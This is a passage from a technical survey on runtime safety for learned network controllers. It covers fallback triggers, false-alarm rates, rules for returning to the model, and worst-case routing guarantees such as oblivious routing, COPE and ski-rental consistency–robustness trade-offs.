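*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares triggers for switching to the fallback based on unfamiliar inputs, policy disagreement and value disagreement. The experiment was on video streaming, so it is indirect evidence about routing. The learned controller was Pensieve, and the fallback was a simple rule that chooses the bitrate based on the amount of video in the viewer's buffer.

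Each viewing session's quality-of-experience score is the sum of the bitrates of all its pieces, minus a penalty proportional to the total time playback stalled, minus the total size of the changes in bitrate between consecutive pieces.

Rotman and colleagues used six datasets of connection speeds. Two were recorded on a 3G network in Norway and a 4G network in Belgium, and four were generated at random from probability distributions. They trained a version of Pensieve on each dataset and tested each version on all six. This gave 30 pairs in which the training and test datasets differed, and six in which they were the same, with separate parts used for training and testing.

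The input trigger used a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around a small region containing most of the training samples and classifies anything outside it as unfamiliar. It doesn't need examples of unfamiliar conditions. At each step, the trigger calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten latest speed measurements. Each sample combined the five latest pairs of these figures, or the 30 latest for the synthetic data, which varied more. After three unfamiliar samples in a row, the system switched to the buffer-based rule.

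The other two triggers each used an ensemble (a group of models trained alike) of five. One ensemble consisted of five complete controllers and the other of five value estimators for a single controller. At each step, the trigger discarded the two outputs farthest from the average and measured how much the remaining three differed:

$$U_\pi=\sum_{i=1}^{3}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p),\qquad U_V=\sum_{i=1}^{3}|V_i-\bar V| .$$

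Here $p_i$ is one controller's set of probabilities for the six bitrates, $V_i$ is one value estimate, and a bar marks the average of the three. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The system fell back when the variance of $U$ over the last five steps exceeded a threshold several times in a row. Because it uses the variance, this rule would miss disagreement that was high but steady from the start.

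A trigger can look very safe by falling back all the time, so Rotman and colleagues made the comparison fair by adjusting the ensemble thresholds until all three triggers gave the same quality of experience on familiar data. In all six matched tests, the protected controller did better than the buffer-based rule but worse than Pensieve alone. Some false alarms are unavoidable, so protection reduces performance even when conditions are familiar.

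On mismatched data, unprotected Pensieve usually did worse than the buffer-based rule and sometimes worse than choosing bitrates at random. All three triggers improved its minimum, mean and median scores over the 30 pairs.

| Trigger | Minimum | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Highest | Highest | About the same as value disagreement | Lower than value disagreement |
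| Value disagreement | Second | Second | About the same as unfamiliar inputs | Highest |
| Policy disagreement | Far lower than the others | Worse than random choice | Slightly the highest | Lower than value disagreement |

Policy disagreement had both the best median and the worst mean, which suggests it did well on most pairs and failed badly on a few. Rotman and colleagues think this is because the five controllers had learned different good policies, so they disagreed even on familiar data. Calibration then had to set the threshold high to avoid constant false alarms, so the trigger missed cases in which Pensieve was failing.

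The input trigger was the safest because it falls back whenever conditions look unfamiliar. The value-disagreement trigger sometimes kept using Pensieve in unfamiliar conditions that Pensieve could handle, which explains this trigger's higher maximum.

The input trigger was also by far the fastest to train. Its support vector machine took less than eight seconds, compared with about eight hours for each controller and four hours for each value estimator. All three triggers needed at most about 4 milliseconds per decision, which is negligible for video and would also be negligible for routing updates made every five minutes.

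Rotman and colleagues call these findings preliminary. The 30 pairs come from only six datasets, and two of the synthetic datasets use the same type of distribution with different shapes. They tested one learned controller with one fallback and left the effect of different thresholds to later research. The mismatched sessions were also unfamiliar from the start, whereas a routing trigger would often need to detect a sudden change in otherwise ordinary traffic.

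### Later tests of triggers

Value disagreement remains a popular signal. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses it to detect unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses it in a simulated electricity grid to decide when a learned controller should hand over to a conservative optimizer.

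Zhang separates two kinds of uncertainty. Each value model estimates a range of possible results instead of a single number. If the models all estimate a similar, wide range, the situation is inherently random, and more training data wouldn't change that. If the models estimate different ranges, they lack relevant training data. Only this second kind of uncertainty triggers the fallback. The distinction matters in routing too, because demand can be unpredictable in ways that a well-trained controller already takes into account.

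The amount of disagreement that should cause concern varies by task. *UNIQ* (2026) gives this as the reason for calibrating the signal, so an operator can't simply copy a threshold from another network.

Some faults are much harder to detect than others. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors against nine kinds of fault in a simulated lunar lander. Several detectors reliably identified corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime, but they had much more trouble with delayed observations and with faults that changed the effect of the controller's actions. In routing, a delayed demand matrix would look normal because it was correct a few minutes earlier. The effect of the controller's actions could change if a router failed to apply the split ratios it received.

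A trigger can also detect known failure patterns instead of unfamiliar conditions. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) searches for conditions in which a learned controller does far worse than the best of several standard heuristics, then turns recurring patterns in these failures into threshold rules on the controller's observations. When a rule matches, the system applies a limited correction in the direction that worked for the heuristic. Otherwise, it carries out the controller's decision unchanged.

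In tests on video streaming, congestion control and load balancing, one round of such rules shrank the largest performance gaps by 79 to 85 percent. The method doesn't override the model in harmless new conditions, but it misses any failure that doesn't resemble those the search found. An operator's choice between this method and an input trigger depends on whether false alarms or missed failures would do more harm.

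Triggers also need updating as conditions change. *SafeLink-Agent* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies video over Starlink, a satellite internet service whose connections vary with time and location. A language model proposes changes to a controller's settings or to the checks that run alongside it. A separate program replays recorded sessions and accepts a change only if it reduces severe stalls in the new conditions without doing unacceptable harm in the old ones. The resulting checks cut the average share of sessions with severe stalls from 39 to 9.8 percent for three learned controllers, including Pensieve. The replay can't test a new check in conditions nobody has recorded.

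### How many false alarms are too many?

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If a trigger raises a false alarm on 1 percent of them, the system falls back needlessly about 2.9 times a day.

Genuine failures may be very rare. If the model is unreliable in one interval out of 10,000, a trigger that catches every such interval but has a 1 percent false-alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms for each genuine one. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that even a 1 percent rate is unacceptable for a tool that alerts operators, because they would stop trusting it. A system that switches to a fallback automatically can tolerate more false alarms than one that alerts a person, provided the fallback can carry the current traffic.

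Rotman and colleagues' three-in-a-row rule can greatly reduce false alarms. If alarms are independent, the chance that any given three consecutive decisions all raise false alarms is $0.01^3$, or one in a million. At 288 decisions a day, the rule would cause a false fallback about once every nine and a half years.

Network alarms are unlikely to be independent, because an unusual traffic pattern or a faulty measurement often lasts longer than one interval. If each alarm has a 50 percent chance of persisting into the next interval, the chance of three in a row is $0.01\times0.5\times0.5$, or 0.25 percent. The trigger then meets its condition about 0.7 times a day, counting each interval of a long run separately, which is still a quarter of the original rate. An operator should therefore measure how long false alarms last before relying on this rule.

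Waiting for more alarms also delays the response to real failures. With five-minute updates, the third alarm comes at least ten minutes after the first. If each check has an independent 80 percent chance of detecting a real problem, a single alarm takes about 6 minutes on average and three in a row take about 24.

A cumulative-sum test can respond faster to large changes. Mittag and colleagues include one among their eight detectors. It keeps a running total,

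$$g_t=\max(0,\;g_{t-1}+e_t-m-k),$$

where $e_t$ is the latest warning score, $m$ is its normal average and $k$ is an allowance for small fluctuations. The trigger raises an alarm when $g$ reaches a limit. If $m$ is 1, $k$ is 0.5 and the limit is 4, a jump in the score to 6 raises the alarm at the first check. A rise to only 2 adds 0.5 each time, so the alarm comes after eight checks, or 40 minutes. A brief small rise fades from the total without causing an alarm.

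Combining many measurements from the same moment can also reduce false alarms. Krentsel and colleagues' system, CrossCheck, does this for a production WAN with a conventional controller. It checks the controller's inputs because incorrect ones caused more than a third of the network's major outages over five years.

CrossCheck uses the demand matrix to calculate the load each link should have, and compares it with the load the routers measured. To set the thresholds, Krentsel and colleagues used data from two weeks when operators believed the network was healthy. The two figures differed by at most 5.6 percent in three quarters of those comparisons, so they counted a link as consistent if the difference was no larger than that. They then set CrossCheck to raise an alarm if fewer than 71.4 percent of links were consistent, just below the lowest share in the healthy period. A faulty counter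 affects only the links near it, whereas a wrong demand matrix produces discrepancies across the network.

CrossCheck ran alongside the real controller for four weeks, without authority over it, and raised no false alarms. It also detected a software bug that had doubled every demand in one copy of the database, which the existing checks had missed. But four weeks is a short test. If false alarms came at random about once every nine days, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in four weeks.

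Operators told Krentsel and colleagues that existing checks, which rely on past experience, could reject unusual but correct inputs, for example during a disaster that disables many routers. CrossCheck tests for consistency rather than familiarity, so it would accept such inputs if the routers' measurements agreed with them. For the same reason, it would accept C's sudden traffic, so a learned controller would still need some other protection against unfamiliar demand.

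### When should the model take over again?

A system that falls back also needs a rule for returning to the model, or one false alarm would disable the model permanently. Rotman and colleagues describe no such rule. Their test video lasted only about 16 minutes, whereas a routing controller runs continuously.

Returning to the model as soon as the alarm stops can fail if the trigger uses measured performance. When C sends 3 units, the trained split gives an MLU of 1.2 and the system falls back. The MLU drops to 0.9, the alarm stops, and the system returns to the model's split, which overloads path 2 again. The system would keep alternating for as long as C kept sending, much as the ARPANET's routes did.

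The low MLU shows that the fallback works, but it isn't evidence about the model. To evaluate the model, the system should keep running it without carrying out its proposals. In routing, a program can calculate the load each proposal would have caused under the current demands. Here the proposal would put 6 units on path 2, which has a capacity of 5, so the system would keep the fallback in place. The calculation is imperfect because senders might behave differently under the model's routes.

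The condition for returning to the model should also be stricter than the one for falling back. Suppose C's traffic alternates between 1.9 and 2.1 units, which moves the MLU under the trained split between 0.98 and 1.02. With a limit of 1 for both decisions, the system could switch every five minutes, and each switch would move 3 units of traffic, which can cause congestion. Under a better rule, the system would fall back when the calculated MLU exceeded 1 and return only after the model's proposals had kept it at or below 0.8 for an hour. For the system to return, C would have to send no more than 1 unit throughout that hour.

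Such caution makes false alarms more harmful. If the system returns to the model only after an hour without an alarm, a trigger that gives false alarms on 1 percent of decisions would keep it on the fallback for more than two and a half hours a day. That may be acceptable when the fallback's MLU is 0.9 and the model's is 0.6. But if A is sending 12 units, the fallback overloads path 1 for the whole hour. The rule should allow an earlier return when the fallback is overloading a link and the model's proposal would not.

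### Why no detector recognizes every unfamiliar input

Better detectors can reduce these errors, but there are theoretical limits. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 conference paper, ask when a detector can learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. A learning method $A$ succeeds in their sense if

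$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S))-\inf_{h\in H}R_D(h)\Big]\le\epsilon(n)\quad\text{for every } D ,$$

where $\epsilon(n)$ shrinks to zero as the number of training examples $n$ grows. $S$ is the training data, $D$ is a possible mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $R_D$ is a detector's average error on that mixture. $H$ is the set of detectors the method can choose from. With enough data, the method must come arbitrarily close to the best detector in $H$, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

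Fang and colleagues prove that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone is impossible in general when the two kinds of input can overlap. If the same input can come from either kind of condition, the best response depends on how often each condition occurs, which familiar examples do not show. In routing, for example, path 2's capacity can fall from 5 units to 2 without changing the demand matrix. A detector that receives only demand matrices cannot detect that loss, however long it is trained. The operator would need to give it link capacities as well.

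Learning to detect unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues show that detectors based on ordinary fully connected neural networks can succeed only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, enough training data would include every familiar input, and the detector could treat the rest as unfamiliar. Traffic counters record a finite number of values, but there are far too many possible demand matrices for any operator to observe them all.

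These results rule out a universal detector, but a detector for particular changes can still work. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which learning is possible, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform guarantee, which roughly means that the amount of training data needed can differ from case to case. However, an operator then doesn't know in advance how much data a particular case needs.

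An explicit rule is enough for some changes. An operator could trigger the fallback whenever a site that was silent throughout training starts to send, which would catch C in the first interval after its traffic appeared in the measurements. This rule might fire often in a network with many silent sites, and it would miss unfamiliar combinations of demands from active sites.

### Manipulating the trigger

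The trigger misses a failure if the warning signal stays in its normal range while the model makes bad decisions, and the system falls back needlessly if the signal looks alarming while the model is working well. Someone who can shape traffic or alter measurements may be able to cause either error. Zhang notes that false data injected into an electricity grid's control system can evade conventional anomaly detection.

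Switching to the fallback needlessly can do damage if the fallback handles current demand poorly, as it does when A sends 12 units. A slow return rule makes this worse because a brief disturbance can then keep the model out of use for an hour.

Independent measurements make manipulation harder because an attacker would have to alter several consistently. Krentsel and colleagues prove that CrossCheck can repair any corruption of the counters on a single link if the demands, paths and other counters are correct. In simulations, CrossCheck raised no false alarms until more than 30 percent of counters wrongly read zero. But these faults were simulated, and a deliberate attacker could choose which measurements to change.

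A trigger that automatically recalibrates its thresholds on recent traffic can also miss a gradual change, because the thresholds shift with the traffic and no alarm goes off. Operators can limit this risk by recalibrating only on traffic from periods they have checked.

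## What can be guaranteed when the advice may be wrong?

A trigger can miss a failure, so an operator may also want a guarantee that limits the damage even then. Verifying the model is rarely practical, but a program can easily compute the maximum link utilization (MLU) of one proposed traffic split for a known demand matrix. Most available guarantees start from that calculation.

### Comparing each proposal with the fallback

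Before each change of routes, the system can compute the MLU of the model's split $x_m$ and of the fallback's split $x_f$ for the latest demand matrix $D$. It then uses the model's split only if

$$\mathrm{MLU}(x_m,D)\;\le\;(1+e)\,\mathrm{MLU}(x_f,D),$$

where $e$ is a margin that the operator chooses, such as 0.1.

If the proposal passes, the system's MLU is at most $1+e$ times the fallback's, because that is the condition for passing. If it fails, the system uses the fallback and has the fallback's MLU. So the MLU for $D$ never exceeds $1+e$ times the fallback's, whatever model made the proposal.

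The system also never does worse than the model on that matrix, since it rejects a proposal only when the fallback is better. With $e=0$, it always gets the lower of the two figures. The main reason to allow a margin is to avoid changing routes for a trivial gain.

This limit is loose when the fallback is poor. Suppose ten equal paths join two sites and the fallback sends everything over one of them. Its MLU is ten times the optimum, the worst that any split of that traffic can produce, so every proposal would pass. If the fallback's MLU is never more than $\rho$ times the optimum, the system's is never more than $(1+e)\rho$ times the optimum. An operator therefore has a reason to choose a fallback with a known worst case.

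A more serious gap is that demand can change after the check. When C sends nothing in the example network, the trained split passes with an MLU of 0.6, against 0.9 for the shortest-path fallback. If C then starts sending 3 units, the trained split's MLU rises to 1.2.

Recorded traffic contains changes like this. *COPE* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2006) tested a controller that gave each interval the best possible routes for the previous interval's demand. No fallback can beat those routes on that earlier demand, so they would pass any comparison that used it. On the Abilene network, they still sent one link 120 percent of its capacity on March 23, 2004, and 181 percent on March 27. Traffic also surged on March 25, but it built up gradually and the controller kept pace.

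### Checking every demand in a range

The operator can close the gap by checking each proposal against every demand that might arrive before the next update. Suppose A sends 9 units and C could send anything from 0 to 3. The fallback's MLU is 0.9 across that range, so a 10% margin sets the limit at 0.99. The trained split puts 3 of A's units on path 2, and the check rejects it because its MLU exceeds the limit once C sends more than 1.95 units.

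This check can be as easy as the original one, even though the range contains infinitely many demand matrices. The split ratios stay fixed while demand varies, so extra demand never lowers the load on any link. If each demand has its own upper limit, every link carries its highest load when all demands are at their limits, so the program needs to check only that matrix. If demands also share a limit, for example because a site can't send more than its access lines carry, the worst matrix can differ from link to link. Wang and colleagues show how to find the worst load on each link by solving a linear program.

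Rejecting the trained split leaves the network with the fallback's MLU of 0.9, which is not the best available. If $x$ is the share of A's traffic on path 1, that path's utilization is $0.9x$. Path 2 is busiest when C sends 3 units, and its utilization is then $(9(1-x)+3)/5$. One figure rises with $x$ and the other falls, so the highest MLU over the range is lowest where they meet:

$$0.9x=\frac{12-9x}{5}\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=\frac{8}{9},\quad \mathrm{MLU}=0.8 .$$

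With eight ninths of A's traffic on path 1, the MLU is 0.8 for any amount C sends up to 3 units. This protection raises the MLU from 0.6 to 0.8 on ordinary days, when C sends nothing.

The MLU depends on how wide a range the operator chooses to protect against. Protecting against up to 1 unit from C gives an MLU of 0.67, and each further unit adds about 0.07. At 4.5 units, the best split is the shortest-path fallback, so even ordinary traffic is routed that cautiously and the model adds nothing. But a range that is too narrow leaves out the surge that causes the overload.

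### Mixing the two splits

The system can also mix the model's split with the fallback's instead of choosing between them. If the model's share of the mixture is $\lambda$, each link's load is the weighted average of its loads under the two splits. No link in the mixture can be fuller than the weighted average of the two MLUs, so

$$\mathrm{MLU}(\lambda x_m+(1-\lambda)x_f,\,D)\;\le\;\lambda\,\mathrm{MLU}(x_m,D)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{MLU}(x_f,D).$$

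This is the same convexity that DOTE's training relies on. It holds for every demand matrix, including matrices nobody expected.

A half-and-half mixture of the trained split and the shortest-path fallback puts five sixths of A's traffic on path 1. When C sends nothing, the mixture's MLU is 0.75, halfway between the trained split's 0.6 and the fallback's 0.9. When C sends 3 units, the mixture's MLU is 0.9, lower than the 1.05 average of the other two. This happens because the trained split's highest utilization is on path 2, while the fallback's is on path 1.

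Mixing needs neither a forecast nor a trigger, so it already protects the network in the first interval of a surge. However, a bad enough proposal can still do harm. If the model's MLU is six times the optimum and the fallback's is twice the optimum, an even mixture could have an MLU four times the optimum. When C sends 5 units, the mixture has an MLU of 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the fallback alone.

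An operator can use the range check to set the model's share, $\lambda$. For example, suppose no link may be more than 90 percent full when C sends up to 3 units. Path 2 then receives up to $3\lambda+3$ units and may carry 4.5, so $\lambda$ can be at most one half.

### Routes for any demand at all

Demand-oblivious routing prepares for every possible demand matrix. It is usually measured by the performance ratio, which is a routing's MLU divided by the lowest MLU achievable for the same demand. A network's oblivious ratio is the smallest worst-case performance ratio that any fixed routing can guarantee.

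In the example network, doubling every demand doubles both the routing's MLU and the optimum, so their ratio doesn't change. We therefore only need to consider demands that the best routing could just carry, which means at most 15 units in total and at most 5 from C. Path 1 is fullest when A sends all 15, with a utilization of $1.5x$. Path 2 is fullest when A sends 10 and C sends 5, with a utilization of $3-2x$. These are equal when $x$ is 6/7, and with that split the MLU is at most 9/7 of the optimum, or about 29 percent above it, for any demand matrix.

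Harald Räcke proved that every undirected network has an oblivious routing whose ratio is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the network's size. (The logarithm only doubles when a network grows from 100 nodes to 10,000.) His construction took too long to compute. *Optimal Oblivious Routing in Polynomial Time* (Azar, Cohen and colleagues, 2006) gives a faster method that finds the best ratio for any particular network, directed or undirected.

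That method was still impractical for large networks, according to Applegate and Cohen (2008), in *Method and Apparatus for Efficient Routing of Variable Traffic*, a patent application. They replace it with a single linear program of manageable size. The difficulty is that a limit on the ratio imposes one constraint for every possible demand matrix, and there are infinitely many. The program avoids this by giving each link $e$ its own set of prices $\pi_e(m)$, one for every link $m$ in the network. If $g_{st}(e)$ is the fraction of the demand from $s$ to $t$ that crosses link $e$, the prices must satisfy

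$$\frac{g_{st}(e)}{c_e}\;\le\;\min_{p\in P_{st}}\sum_{m\in p}\pi_e(m)\;\;\text{for all } s,t,\qquad \sum_m c_m\,\pi_e(m)\;\le\; r .$$

The left-hand condition means that each unit of a demand adds no more to link $e$'s utilization than the total weight of that demand's lowest-weight path. If the demands fit within the network's capacity, the sum of each demand times its path weight is at most $r$, so they can't raise link $e$'s utilization above $r$.

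For path 2 in the example, prices of 1/35 on path 1 and 1/5 on path 2 are enough. A sends a seventh of its traffic over path 2, so each of A's units adds $\tfrac17\cdot\tfrac15=\tfrac1{35}$ to that path's utilization, and each of C's units adds 1/5. The total price of the network's capacity is $10/35+5/5$, which is 9/7 again.

Wang and colleagues report that Applegate and Cohen found oblivious ratios of around 2 in real networks. Wang and colleagues' own figures are similar, at 1.853 for Abilene, 2.014 for a map of the Abovenet network, and 2.045 for an unnamed large American internet provider. These are worst cases, but even on normal traffic, oblivious routing was typically 30 to 90 percent above the optimum in their tests. Applegate and Cohen thought an overhead of this size would matter to internet providers.

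### Capping the worst case

COPE (common-case optimization with penalty envelope), a method by Wang and colleagues, keeps a guarantee for all demands but does not optimize for the worst one. The envelope is a cap $r$ on the performance ratio, set slightly above the network's oblivious ratio. Among the routings that stay within the cap for every possible demand matrix, COPE chooses the best one for predicted traffic. The prediction is the set of all weighted averages of the matrices recorded the day before (and, for Abilene, on the same day a week earlier).

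In the example network, a cap of 1.4 requires $3-2x\le1.4$, so at least 80 percent of A's traffic must take path 1. If C is predicted to send no traffic, COPE would choose exactly 80 percent. The table compares this split with the others.

| Share of A's traffic on path 1 | MLU, C silent | MLU, C sends 3 | Worst ratio for any demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% (trained split) | 0.60 | 1.20 | 1.67 |
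| 80% (COPE with a cap of 1.4) | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.40 |
| 83% (even mixture) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| 86% (oblivious) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 1.29 |
| 89% (best for C from 0 to 3) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.33 |
| 100% (shortest path) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

Slightly loosening the cap brought a large improvement on recorded traffic. For the unnamed provider, raising it from 2.05 to 2.2 lowered the median performance ratio by 23 percent. On Abilene, raising it from 1.85 to 2.0 lowered the median by 18 percent. Loosening the caps further gained little.

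Over a month of the provider's hourly traffic, methods that relied on predictions alone stayed within 20 percent of the optimum about half the time. But in its worst hour each exceeded 3.5 times the optimum, and one exceeded eight times. Oblivious routing never exceeded 2.04 times the optimum, but it was above 1.5 times in almost every hour. COPE's ratio to the optimum was usually about 6 percent higher than the best prediction-only method's, and its worst hour was better than oblivious routing's.

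COPE doesn't use machine learning, but its cap could serve as the deterministic check in an advisory design. A checker can test any split a neural network proposes against the cap by solving one linear program per link. Finding the best routing under the cap is much harder, because it requires a single large linear program with the constraints for every link.

A cap on the ratio can still allow overload when the network is busy, so an operator who mainly wants to avoid overload should cap the MLU itself over a realistic range of demands. Wang and colleagues also formulate that version, but they test only the cap on the ratio.

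### Learning which range to prepare for

Protection over a range is useful only if the range is right, and the best range changes with the traffic. In *LARRI*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues train a neural network to account for these changes. They first measured how quickly routes go out of date on BRAIN, a research network in Berlin that records demand every minute. They computed the best routes for each five minutes of traffic and applied them to the next five. The MLU was more than 30 percent above the optimum in 28.7 percent of the minutes, or about seven hours a day. Updating the routes every minute hardly helped.

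LARRI learns by imitation. For each interval in the training data, Ye and colleagues look up the range of demands that occurred in the next interval and solve a linear program for the split ratios with the lowest worst-case performance ratio over that range. A graph neural network learns to reproduce those ratios from the five most recent demand matrices. In operation, the network outputs routes directly, without explicitly predicting a range. If the training works, the routes are cautious when traffic is about to fluctuate and near-optimal when it isn't.

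In the example, a range of 0 to 3 units for C gives a target of 80 percent on path 1. With that split, the MLU is 20 percent above the optimum whether C sends nothing or 3 units. The target differs from the earlier eight ninths because LARRI limits the ratio of the MLU to the optimum, whereas the earlier calculation limited the MLU itself.

On BRAIN, LARRI's worst performance ratio was 1.83, 4.6 percent better than COPE's, and it did better than COPE on 95 percent of the test matrices. On CERNET, a Chinese research network with steadier traffic, LARRI was slightly worse than methods that plan for a single matrix on most matrices, but 10 to 21 percent better in extreme cases.

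The largest difference was in computing time. COPE took 6.9 hours on a 22-node network and more than a day on networks of 30 and 42 nodes. The linear program that supplies LARRI's training targets took 36.5 minutes on the 42-node network, and LARRI's neural network took 1.9 seconds.

LARRI gains this speed by giving up the guarantee. The routings it is trained to imitate have a proven worst case over the range, but the neural network's outputs don't. On Abilene, LARRI performed slightly worse than oblivious routing in extreme cases, and Ye and colleagues suggest that the traffic in those cases was unlike its training data. An operator could restore a guarantee by checking each routing LARRI proposes over a chosen range before using it, with an oblivious routing as the fallback.

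### Consistency and robustness

Computer scientists have a general theory of decisions that rely on predictions of unknown quality, and it uses two measures. Consistency is the worst-case ratio of an algorithm's cost to the optimal cost when the prediction is exactly right. Robustness is the worst-case ratio over all predictions, however wrong. An ideal algorithm would have a consistency of 1 and be as robust as the best algorithm that doesn't use predictions.

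*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper) works out the trade-off for the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 unit a day or buy them for $b$ units, but doesn't know how many days the season will last. A skier who did know would pay the smaller of $b$ and the number of days. Without a prediction, the best deterministic rule is to rent for $b-1$ days and buy on day $b$, which never costs more than twice that minimum.

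A network operator faces a similar choice when a traffic surge makes the current routes worse. Keeping them degrades service in every interval, like renting, while moving the traffic causes a single larger disruption, like buying. A model might predict how long the surge will last.

Following the prediction completely means buying on the first day if it is at least $b$ days and otherwise renting for the whole season. This has a consistency of 1 but no robustness, because a skier who expects a short season could go on renting forever. Kumar and colleagues instead choose a number $k$ between 0 and 1. If the prediction is at least $b$ days, the skier buys at the start of day $kb$. If it is shorter, the skier waits until day $b/k$. (Both figures are rounded up.)

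Suppose the prediction is for a long season. A skier who buys on day $kb$ spends at most $b+kb$. If the prediction is right, the optimum is $b$, so the ratio is at most $1+k$. If the season ends on the day of purchase, renting throughout would have cost $kb$, and the ratio is at most

$$\frac{b+kb}{kb}=1+\frac1k .$$

If a prediction of a short season is right, the skier only rents, which is optimal. If it is wrong and the season is long, the skier spends at most $b/k+b$ when $b$ would have been enough, so the ratio is again at most $1+1/k$. The rule therefore has a consistency of $1+k$ and a robustness of $1+1/k$.

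With $k=0.5$, the limits are 1.5 and 3. If skis cost 10 units and a long season is predicted, the skier buys at the start of day 5 and spends 14 in total. That is 1.4 times the optimum if the season is long, and 2.8 times if it ends on day 5. If a short season is predicted but the season lasts 20 days or more, the skier spends 29, or 2.9 times the optimum.

| $k$ | Limit if the prediction is right | Limit for any prediction |
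|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

At $k=1$, the rule does not depend on the prediction and has the original limit of 2. Lowering $k$ improves the result when the prediction is right but worsens the limit when it is wrong. No deterministic rule can avoid this tradeoff, because to spend at most $1+k$ times the optimum in a long season, the skier must buy by about day $kb$. If the season ends that day, the skier has spent about $1+1/k$ times the optimum.

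Choosing the day of purchase at random improves both figures. With $k=0.5$ and a high purchase price, Kumar and colleagues' randomized rule has a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54, averaged over its random choices. The two measures come from earlier work on caching by Lykouris and Vassilvitskii. Other researchers have since extended the ski-rental results and improved the caching ones, according to *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020).

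The comparison rule from the start of this section looks excellent by these measures. Its MLU is optimal when the model's split is optimal, and otherwise at most $(1+e)\rho$ times the optimum. It avoids the skier's trade-off only because it assumes that the demand matrix is already known and that changing routes carries no penalty.

### When changing routes has a cost

Routes chosen only for the lowest MLU change a great deal. In *Robust Path Selection in Software-defined WANs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pouryousef, Gao and Towsley (2022) counted the paths that differed between the best solutions for consecutive intervals. In half of the cases, at least 300 paths changed on a 25-node AT&T network, compared with five or six on their 12-node version of Abilene.

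Pouryousef and colleagues trained a neural network to choose a set of paths that stays fixed for several intervals, while a linear program sets the split ratios. If the chosen set leaves any demand without a path, the software adds the shortest one. In simulation, this method raised the maximum link utilization by about 25 percent over optimizing every interval separately, while equal-cost multipath and oblivious routing raised it by about 55 percent. The shortest-path rule ensures that every demand has a route, but they give no limit on congestion.

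To prove such a limit, theorists add a price for movement to the cost of each decision. For routing, the total cost would be

$$\sum_t\Big[\mathrm{MLU}(x_t,D_t)+\beta\,\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert\Big],$$

where $\beta$ is the cost of changing the split ratios by one unit of distance. Nicolas Christianson, Tinashe Handina and Adam Wierman studied problems of this form in *Chasing Convex Bodies and Functions with Black-Box Advice* (2022). They show that an algorithm that only switches between the model's decisions and a fallback's can't guarantee a cost below three times the model's while keeping any limit on robustness.

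The factor of three arises because the system may have to abandon the model's routes and later return to them. Suppose the model keeps moving its routes farther from the fallback's, while the fallback's total cost stays small. A system that follows the model must eventually turn back, or its cost would grow without limit relative to the optimum. If its cost has reached 10 units by then, returning to the fallback adds another 10. If conditions then change in the model's favor, rejoining the model adds 10 more, bringing the system's total to 30 units, compared with the model's 10.

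Mixing the two sets of decisions does better because the system can move part of the way between them. Christianson, Handina and Wierman's mixing algorithm can bring the cost close to $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) times the model's. When the possible decisions lie within a bounded region, as split ratios do, another version can bring the cost as close to the model's as the operator likes. In both cases, the robustness limit weakens as the margin shrinks.

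### Which assumptions fail in real networks?

These results assume that the system learns the cost of each option before it chooses. In traffic engineering, the system usually sets the split ratios before the demand arrives, so a guarantee holds only for the demands that the operator included in the calculation.

The theory also adds up costs over time, so past savings can offset later failures. Suppose an operator wants the total cost to stay within 10 percent of what the fallback alone would have cost. The system can ensure this by following the model only if the total would stay within that limit after adding the cost of the coming interval and of a move back to the fallback. In the example network with C silent, suppose each move between the trained split and the shortest path costs 0.3. The system stays on the fallback for three intervals, until the 10 percent allowance is large enough,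 and then moves to the trained split. Ten intervals later, its total cost is 9.0 units, compared with 11.7 for the fallback alone.

C then starts sending 3 units. The trained split's MLU is 1.2, but the accumulated savings allow the system to keep using it for 17 more five-minute intervals, or 85 minutes. Path 2 is overloaded by 20 percent during that time, even though the total stays within its limit. Spare capacity in the previous hour doesn't help users who lose packets now. For congestion, an operator should therefore require each interval to meet the limit separately, as the comparison rule does.

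A single penalty per unit of distance also describes route changes poorly. Moving a large demand between two installed paths changes only a few split ratios, whereas replacing hundreds of lightly used paths requires updating many routers but moves little traffic. How disruptive a change is also depends on whether packets are lost during it.

Demand may also react to the routes, because senders can slow down when links overload. Wang and colleagues' tests, like DOTE's, leave this out.

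Every ratio in this section applies to a particular set of working links. Wang and colleagues say the computed routing is no longer valid when a link that carries substantial traffic fails. They recommend preparing a separate routing in advance for each failure of an important link. A partial failure also weakens the guarantee. If path 2's capacity falls from 5 units to 2, the oblivious split's worst ratio rises from 1.29 to 1.71.

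## How well have learned controllers with a fallback performed in tests?

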